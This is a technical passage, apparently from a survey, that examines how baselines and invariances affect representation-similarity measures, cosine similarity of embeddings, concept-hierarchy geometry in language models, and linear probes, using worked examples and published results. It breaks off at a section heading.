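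In an example with invented numbers, a vision model has a layer with 225 effective dimensions, a small language model has one with 100, and a large language model has one with 400. With 1,024 inputs, the average chance CKA with the vision model is √(225 × 100)/1,023 = 0.15 for the small model and √(225 × 400)/1,023 = 0.29 for the large one. The thresholds are slightly above these averages, at 0.15 and 0.30 after rounding. If the measured scores are 0.32 and 0.44, the large model looks more similar to the vision model than the small one does. But the calibrated scores are (0.32 − 0.15)/0.85 = 0.20 and (0.44 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.20, so the whole increase in the measured score came from chance similarity.

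### What changed after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to all 204 pairs of 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability. They calculated the scores that take more computation for only 48 of the pairs.

| Score | Pairs | Before calibration | After calibration |
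|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears after calibration, but that models do converge on which inputs they place near each other. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It does not extend to exact distances, because a Gaussian CKA narrow enough to depend only on very close points was near 1 before calibration and near 0 afterwards. Video models gave similar results.

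A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not zero. The 204 pairs include only 12 different language models, so they are far from 204 independent observations. The scores also depend on which pairs are used. On the 48 pairs, the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The Procrustes distance figures come from this subset, so they are not directly comparable with those for all 204 pairs.

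After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, mostly with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This is good evidence that vision and language models share some global structure, but the calibration weakens the evidence that they share more of it as language models improve.

The p-values depend on exchangeability, the assumption that if the two models were unrelated, every pairing of their rows would be equally likely. Grouped data can violate this. Suppose the inputs are 100 frames from each of 10 videos. Two models may both place frames of the same video close together because the frames are nearly identical. Shuffling all the frames destroys these groups, so the shuffled scores are too low and the real score looks more significant than it is. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves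 the groups, for example by exchanging whole videos.

Row shuffling also cannot separate learned similarity from similarity that comes directly from the inputs, because it destroys both. In Armenta's experiment, the similarity between trained and untrained classifiers was small but well above the shuffled level, so an untrained network could pass this test. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But by the formula d/(d + D), a random linear layer gives this result only if the inputs have many more effective dimensions than the layer has neurons. Images may not meet this condition, so a study of learned similarity needs untrained networks as a second control.

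### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself hide a trend, because the pair of layers with the highest chance level may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose one pair has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has a CKA of 0.36 and a chance level of 0.35. The maximum is 0.40, but the second pair raises the threshold to about 0.35, so the calibrated score is only 0.08. Calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.33. If larger models have layers with higher chance levels, the calibrated maximum can fall even when the best-matching layers have become more similar.

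They tested this on four families of language models, using rank correlations between model size and CKA within each family:

| Language models | Highest CKA over layers | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

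Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, although they had predicted that it would not. The order of the two steps therefore does not fully explain the results.

Debiased CKA should help settle the question because its average under shuffling is exactly zero, but the two papers report conflicting results for it. Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06 in every family. They also prove that with 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of debiased CKA under shuffling is about 0.001 for one pair of layers, so calibration should normally subtract very little. The papers use different correlations and different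 groups of models, but it is not obvious how these differences could produce such a large gap.

Preprocessing can matter more than calibration. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. With this preprocessing, Shi and colleagues found that similarity in the middle layers increased with the size of the BLOOMZ models, with rank correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend that survives row shuffling can therefore depend on whether a few extreme values are clipped.

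### What nearest neighbours can show

CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only which inputs are neighbours. To separate these two differences, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, looked for a global score that does not use distances. For each model, they connected all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every point with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models shared. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also increased with capability after calibration, and it correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.968. When they also required the lengths of shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to agree closely, the scores fell sharply and the trend flattened. They conclude that relations between inputs converge globally as well as locally,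 but distances do not.

The high correlation, however, has a simpler explanation. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree overlap mostly reflects the overlap of single nearest neighbours. In most pairs, the remaining links also agreed more often than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

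The neighbour result also may not be very local. An image's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are the closest 1%, and they may have little in common with it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap with 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models for the same kind of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between images and text also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection.

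An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is still thousands of times higher than chance, but the models disagree about almost all close neighbours. The trend with capability also disappeared among a million items when 10 neighbours were compared, but returned when the closest 1% were compared. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to a change of scale, since an item's 10 nearest neighbours get closer to it as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues agree that the scale changes, but argue that full convergence would require agreement at the finer scale too.

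## Cosine similarity between embeddings and concept directions

Nearest-neighbour lists depend on a measure of closeness, which for embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to words or other items) is usually cosine similarity. Researchers use it to judge whether a model treats two words as similar, or whether its directions for two concepts are related. The angle between two vectors may depend on arbitrary coordinates as well as on what the model computes, even though both vectors come from the same model and there are no networks to align.

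### What changes an angle

The cosine similarity of u and v is uᵀv / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖). Rotating both vectors by Q leaves it unchanged because (Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv and the lengths stay the same. Scaling each vector by its own positive factor also leaves it unchanged. For example, multiplying u by 3 and v by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 30.

Adding a vector a to both u and v changes their dot product to uᵀv + aᵀ(u + v) + ‖a‖². If a is much longer than u and v, ‖a‖² dominates both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine, which approaches 1 for every pair.

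An invertible linear map D changes the dot product to (Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv. Measuring angles after the map is the same as keeping the original vectors and replacing the ordinary inner product with one weighted by G = DᵀD:

cos_D(u, v) = uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv)

All cosines stay the same only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning D is a rotation combined with uniform scaling. For any two vectors that don't lie on one line, we can choose an invertible map that gives them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

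### Matrix factorisation and the free rescaling

A map like this matters only if the model leaves it undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) gives an example from matrix factorisation, a method recommender systems use to predict which items a user will like. The data are a table X with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item and k columns. The rows of B are the item embeddings, the rows of XA are the user embeddings, and the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding is the predicted score.

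Training also penalises large weights, and two versions of the penalty are common:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Let D be a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, since ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The first objective depends on A and B only through this product, so it has the same value for the rescaled solution and the original. The predictions are also identical, but each dimension of the item embeddings has been scaled by its own factor.

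For example, take one user, two items and two embedding dimensions, and multiply the user's first coordinate by d while dividing the items' first coordinates by d:

| d | User | First item | Second item | Predicted scores | Cosine of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 5 and −1 | −0.6 |

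The items are similar, unrelated or opposed, depending on a number that has no effect on the predictions.

The second objective removes this freedom because it penalises the two sets of embeddings separately. Suppose that in one dimension the squared user coordinates and the squared item coordinates each sum to 4, for a total of 8. Multiplying the user coordinates by d = 2 and dividing the item coordinates by d raises the total to 16 + 1 = 17. In general, the total is d²p + q/d², where p and q are the original user and item sums, and it is smallest when the two terms are equal. Training therefore settles on one scale for each dimension. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change their cosine similarities.

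Steck and colleagues also solved both objectives exactly. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, the first objective has a solution where B is a rotation matrix. Its rows are perpendicular, so the cosine between any two different items is 0. Another equally good solution gives quite different similarities. In a simulation with 20,000 users, 1,000 items in five clusters and 50 dimensions, three moderate choices of D produced very different maps of item similarity.

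The second objective gives a unique answer, but the paper leaves open whether its scaling captures similarity in meaning. One proposed remedy is to compute cosines between the rows of XABᵀ, the users' predicted scores, which do not depend on D. Another is to train the model on cosine similarity.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training objective, not the measure. If training keeps every item embedding at length 1, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change those lengths. Models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, normalise their vectors this way before computing the loss. Normalising after training doesn't help, because an unknown D has already distorted the angles.

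Bouhsine's proof assumes only that the items span the whole space, which is too weak. The unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 span the plane and have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. With many items in varied positions, no such rescaling preserves every length, so the conclusion should still hold for most real collections.

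### Inserting a map into a trained network

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) ran the corresponding rewrite check on neural networks. The check multiplies the activations h just before the final classifier by an invertible matrix D and replaces the classifier's weights W with WD⁻¹. The output is unchanged because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

| | Digits, small fully connected network | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network |
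|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the same prediction | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Overlap of ten-nearest-neighbour sets | 0.721 | 0.723 |

The largest change in any logit was about 10⁻⁵, so the rewrite worked. The overlap of 0.72 is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. If two lists of ten share m neighbours, their overlap is m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours. This means about 16% of each list changed, not the 28% or so that Cain infers from the overlap.

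Cain also varied the strength of the map on CIFAR-10, measured by the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch. At a ratio of 1 the map is a rotation, and the cosines did not change, as the theory predicts. At a ratio of 20 they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

The map can be chosen freely only because the next step is linear. Cain says that representations in general are defined only up to an invertible linear map, but applying most such maps before a ReLU would change the function. In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, rotations can be chosen freely but uneven stretches can't. Since rotations don't change cosines, angles there are much less arbitrary than angles between item embeddings under the first objective. The final output of a language model is different, because the next step there is a linear map to the token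 scores.

When vectors are determined only up to an invertible linear map, *whitening* them first makes their cosines unique. Whitening subtracts the mean and multiplies the vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that the variance becomes 1 in every direction. Applying an invertible linear map before whitening only rotates the whitened vectors, which leaves their cosines unchanged. Like CCA, whitening has the drawback that directions with almost no variance count as much as those with the most. In Cain's Digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest-variance one.

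### Do contextual embeddings occupy a narrow cone?

Models such as BERT and GPT-2 give each occurrence of a word its own vector, which depends on the context. In 2019, Ethayarajh reported that even randomly chosen words have high cosine similarity in the upper layers of such models, and that in the last layer of GPT-2 the similarity is close to 1. The vectors seemed to occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. Ethayarajh measured this property, known as *anisotropy*, by the average cosine over random pairs of words.

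Cosine similarity is not invariant to shifts, so an offset shared by all the embeddings can by itself make their average cosine high. If the vectors have mean m and vary independently around it with total variance s², the average cosine is about ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + s²). In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were constant, two words whose embeddings were orthogonal in the other 767 would still have a cosine of about 0.99.

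*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity. A cosine is a sum of terms uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖ · ‖v‖), one per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and recomputed the cosines. The last two columns of the table give the squared correlation between the cosines before and after removal.

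| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three | Squared correlation, one removed | Squared correlation, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
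| Word2Vec (one vector per word) | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

A constant offset would raise all the cosines but hardly change which pairs are most similar. The low correlations show that the dominant dimensions also vary a lot between words, so they largely determine which words look similar. Removing one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer 11 almost completely changed the pattern of similarities between words.

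These dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine had almost no effect. A dimension can have very large activations but very small weights in the next step, much as a rescaling D can enlarge a user's coordinate and shrink the items' coordinates.

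Subtracting the mean vector is the obvious correction, but the resulting drop in average cosine is nearly guaranteed. For any data, the average dot product between independently drawn vectors is zero once the mean is gone. Better evidence comes from a comparison with people. Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 pairs of words whose similarity people had rated, and tested whether the corrected cosines agreed better with the ratings:

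- **Subtracting the mean** helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still had enormous variance.
- **Standardising**, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked best. It improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
- **Removing the mean and the seven largest principal components** generally helped, but agreement remained poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

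After the embeddings were standardised, those from the last layers matched human judgements about as well as those from the middle layers. The decline in information about word meaning towards the output, which earlier studies had inferred from raw cosines, was therefore largely a product of the measure.

Rotating the embeddings shows which parts of this account depend on the axes. The cone would stay exactly as narrow, but no single dimension would stand out, so the coordinate-free description is that a few *directions* dominate. Standardising the rotated embeddings would do little more than subtract the mean, because every dimension would have about the same variance. Standardising works so well on the original embeddings because the dominant directions lie close to individual axes.

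The variance that remains after subtracting the mean is very uneven across directions. The average cosine is a poor measure of this unevenness, because it is near 1 for a perfectly round cloud of points far from the origin and near 0 for a long thin cloud centred on the origin. Covariance-based measures, such as the participation ratio, ignore the offset and detect the unevenness. The narrow cone is a real feature of the raw vectors, but it comes mostly from an offset and a few large directions, so it is not good evidence that these models represent all words alike.

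### Do concept hierarchies have an orthogonal geometry?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent concepts as directions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) uses this hypothesis to derive a geometry for hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog.

Park and colleagues worked at the output of the model, where the score of a token y is the dot product λᵀγ(y) of the final activation λ and the token's *unembedding* vector γ(y). For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ(y) with Aγ(y) and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every score unchanged. Subtracting the same vector from every unembedding changes all the scores by the same amount, which does not affect the probabilities. The predictions therefore don't determine the angles between unembeddings, and Park and colleagues chose to whiten the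 unembeddings.

In their argument, adding the animal vector to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of mammal words relative to bird words. The animal vector must then be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. It must also be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular component. A set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish forms a polytope, a shape with one corner for each category.

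"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested whether a parent category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between a child category's vector and the parent's. The test used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Each category's vector was estimated so that all the category's words have nearly the same projection on it. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0, as predicted. It was not close to 0 when the unembeddings were centred but not whitened, so the result depends on the choice of inner product.

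### The same test on nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on categories that should not have this geometry:

- **Emotions.** Words for joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- **Nonsense.** They made five categories of unrelated objects, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories also appeared orthogonal and formed polytopes.
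- **Random unembeddings.** An untrained matrix gave the same geometry for the animal categories.

The polytopes are unsurprising, because a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form the corners of one, just as three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line.

The orthogonality has two sources. The first is chance, since random directions in n dimensions have cosines of about 1/√n in size, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B. Golechha and colleagues argue that the cosines would have to be clearly smaller than that to show more than chance.

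The second source is the nesting of the word lists. Suppose every token has a vector of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and each category's vector is the mean of its words' vectors. The vector of a parent category with N words then has a squared length of 1/N, and its dot product with the mean of any subset of those words is also 1/N. So the parent's dot product with the child-minus-parent difference is 1/N − 1/N = 0, regardless of what the words mean. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens and invented categories called "blegg" and "lant". Their example works if the token vectors are averaged, but they add them, which gives a dot product of −2 instead of 0.

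### The reply and its new controls

Park and colleagues replied to the critique under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the forum post where it first appeared, and agreed that their experiments lacked sufficient baselines. They disputed the plot of joy and sadness, which used a vector for sadness but none for joy and so could not show the angle between the two. They also argued that some contexts make both joyful and sad words more likely, so the theory does not require joy and sadness to be opposed.

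The revised paper adds several controls. The table compares their results with what simple arithmetic predicts for words that have nothing in common.

| Vectors used | Cosine of parent with child minus parent | Prediction for unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Original, real parent | near 0 | 0 |
| Original, randomly chosen parent | far from 0 | −0.71 for vectors of equal length |
| Shuffled among tokens, all words | near 0 | 0 |
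| Shuffled, separate 70% sample for each category | around −0.2 | −0.14 to −0.24 for typical sizes |
| Original, separate 70% sample for each category | near 0 | −0.14 to −0.24 for typical sizes |

Subtracting a vector from an unrelated one always leaves a difference that points partly away from the subtracted vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the difference and the subtracted vector is −1/√2 ≈ −0.71. Park and colleagues take the random-parent result as a sign that high dimensionality alone does not explain the orthogonality, but this control shows only that real children have something in common with their parents.

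The shuffled vectors with all words confirm the critique, since they produce orthogonality even though they carry no meaning. The 70% samples are more informative because a child's sample is no longer a subset of its parent's. For unrelated words and a parent with N words, the dot product of child and parent is still 1/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7N) because it averages fewer words. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is therefore negative, at −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.14 for one with a fifth.

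The cosine similarities for the original vectors stay near 0 under the same sampling, so these vectors contain real structure, probably because words in a category share a component that hardly depends on which words are sampled. This supports the idea that the vector for "mammal" contains the vector for "animal". It is weaker support for the claim that the model makes the rest of "mammal" perpendicular to "animal", because an unrelated remainder would be nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions anyway.

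The strongest evidence for the shared component comes from a test on held-out words, not from orthogonality. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where 1 means membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also averaged about 0.

In their intervention test, adding a vector for the contrast between plants and animals changed the score difference between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, but the difference between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The test is not fully independent of the fitting, because they had estimated the vector from all the words in these categories, with a method designed to give words in the same category equal projections. This partly explains why the effect on mammals and reptiles was so small.

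A reader of the forum post suspected that ChatGPT's "random" words were not random enough, and repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn from Gemma's vocabulary. These categories also formed polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of the polytope may therefore carry information that its existence doesn't.

### A simpler source of the hierarchy

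*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation for the real structure, the part that shuffling destroys. Words that are close in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and this association declines roughly exponentially with their distance in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart proved that the principal components of embeddings built from such co-occurrences split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In a small hierarchy of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

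They found this pattern in word2vec embeddings, which depend only on co-occurrence, and in Gemma-2B. In both, the leading components matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling the words. The match in Gemma held with and without whitening, so it is more robust than the orthogonality, which disappeared in Park and colleagues' unwhitened test.

Nava and Wyart also applied the parent-and-child test to artificial embeddings generated from the fitted exponential curve alone. The cosines were again close to 0, but not exactly 0. The hierarchy in the embeddings is therefore real, but near-orthogonality is not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for representing hierarchies.

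The dispute also shows that the linear representation hypothesis combines claims with different invariances. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. For example, if a linear function can separate animal words from other words, one can still do so after any invertible linear map is applied to the representations. Whether two concepts are perpendicular, however, depends on the choice of inner product, and evidence that they are requires comparing them with unrelated concepts under the same inner product.

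*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes whitened inner products between concepts. It treats values near zero as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable, and consistent departures from zero as a sign of association. Random directions also give values near zero, so the departures are more informative.

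## Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, by computing w·x + b, where x is a layer's activations. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The choice of coordinates does not affect whether a good weighted sum exists. But training usually penalises large weights, which can make the result depend on the coordinates.

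### How the penalty determines the invariance

Let X be the representation matrix and A an invertible matrix. Multiplying the activations by A and the weights by A⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged, because XA · A⁻¹w = Xw. Without a penalty, the training loss depends only on the predictions, so the best reachable predictions are the same for X and XA. (If there are more neurons than examples, many weight vectors fit equally well, and the training algorithm decides between them.)

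An L2 penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the loss. After the transformation, a probe that makes the same predictions has a penalty of λ‖A⁻¹w‖², which equals the original penalty for every w only if A is a rotation. An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty stays the same for every w only if A does nothing more than reorder neurons and flip their signs.

For example, suppose there are two neurons and the label equals the first one, so the ideal weights are (1, 0):

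| Change to the activations | Weights for the same predictions | L2 cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the neurons and flip both signs | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiply the first neuron by 10 | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A different penalty leads to different predictions. If the two neurons are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error plus 0.75 times the L1 penalty, the best weights on the original axes are (0.25, 0). After the rotation, the best weights are (0, 0), so the probe's predictions don't depend on either neuron.

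Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation before training breaks the rotation invariance of an L2 probe. The probe depends on the activations only through the inner products between rows, XXᵀ, which a rotation preserves. Standardising changes these to XD⁻²Xᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D holds the standard deviations, and a rotation can change D. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the label equals the second. After standardising, the weights that predict the label exactly have a squared length of 1. If we rotate by 45 degrees before standardising, both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the same predictions need weights with a squared length of 50.5.

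These results describe the exact minimum of the loss. Even with an L2 penalty, a probe can depend on the axes if it is trained with Adam and stopped early, or if it is trained with dropout on its inputs, which sets random coordinates to zero during training.

### Why finding a few relevant neurons depends on the axes

Rotation invariance has a drawback when only a few neurons matter. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression has this property with an L2 penalty or no penalty, but not with an L1 penalty.

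Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant learner there is a problem where the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε. Here d is the number of features and ε is the error rate we are willing to accept. The proof has three steps:

1. By a standard result, every learner needs this many examples for some problem in which the label depends on a weighted sum of all d features.
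2. Rotate that problem so that the weighted sum lies along the first axis. The label now depends on one feature.
3. A rotationally invariant learner makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so it needs just as many examples for the easy-looking problem.

With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. Ng also compared the two penalties on 100 training examples with one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. The error stayed very low with the L1 penalty but rapidly approached 50%, no better than guessing, with the L2 penalty.

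The theorem concerns the worst case, so an L2 probe can still learn quickly if the relevant direction has much more variance than the others. Unlike a sparse probe, however, it can never benefit from that direction being a neuron. If a sparse probe can learn a property from few examples and an L2 probe can't, that is evidence that the property lies along a few axes.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used sparse probes in this way in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They allowed each probe at most k neurons and tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property, such as whether the text is Python code. They probed the neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, where the activation function singles out the axes, and argued there is no reason to expect such sparsity in the residual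 stream.

### Rotating the activations and refitting

The simplest check is to rotate the activations, retrain the probe on the same examples, and compare the accuracy. With an L2 penalty, the accuracy must stay the same, as long as any standardising happens before the rotation. A clear change points to a bug, an unfinished training run, or a step that depends on the axes.

Rotation cannot show whether an L2 probe has found anything, because the result is fixed in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists random rotations among the null models for interpretability claims. It defines the p-value as (1 + the number of null scores at least as high as the real one)/(1 + the number of null models). When the null models are rotations, every null score for an L2 probe equals the real one, so the p-value is always 1, however strong the signal.

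Rotation is an informative test for a sparse probe because it can change the probe's accuracy. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with equal, independent noise, and the two classes are four standard deviations apart on one neuron. A probe that uses only this neuron is right 97.7% of the time. A rotation spreads the difference over all 1,000 coordinates. The ten coordinates with the largest differences then account for only about 8% of the squared distance between the classes, so a probe that uses those ten is right about 72% of the time.

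If a sparse probe's accuracy does not fall after rotation, a few random directions work as well as a few neurons, and the accuracy is no evidence that the neurons are special. This can happen when a layer's activations vary in only a few directions. If all the variance lies in ten directions, almost any ten rotated coordinates contain the same information as the whole layer. The rotation test on Gurnee and colleagues' probes would compare the best neuron for each property with the best rotated coordinate, much as Bau and colleagues compared concept counts before and after a rotation.

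### Control tasks and claims about syntax

A probe can also score well by memorising. Most occurrences of a word have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise "dog" can learn that it is a noun, even if the layer does not represent nouns as such. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this ability with a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the 45 real part-of-speech tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

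The table shows their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

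A large hidden layer improves accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but makes memorising much easier. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% on a control task.

The control weakened a claim about where ELMo represents parts of speech. Earlier studies had found slightly higher accuracy in the first layer than in the second, and a linear probe did too (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may therefore have been higher in the first layer only because words are easier to recognise there.

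Hewitt and Liang also used an untrained network as a baseline. It kept ELMo's learned word embeddings but replaced the layers that add context with random ones. A linear probe on this network still predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, so high accuracy on that task is weak evidence that ELMo learned syntax from context. The evidence was stronger for grammatical dependencies, where the simplest probe reached 79.9% on the untrained network, 84.5% on ELMo's second layer and 89.7% on its first.

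A control task gives a word the same tag every time it appears, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is therefore a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. Control accuracy can also depend on the representation, which may make words easy to recognise even though their tags are random, so selectivity describes a probe and a representation together. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, one method reaches 74.48% accuracy on a control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite.

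*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, instead of by its accuracy. This score reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy, and the paper reports that it doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

Researchers who use only linear probes to avoid memorisation can miss information. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe correctly predicted the final multiple-choice answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 31.85% of the time. A probe that could combine activations from many tokens was right 87.98% of the time. This more flexible probe needs a control more than a linear one does, and the experiment included an identical probe trained on random labels as a control.

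### Untrained networks, shuffled labels and random projections

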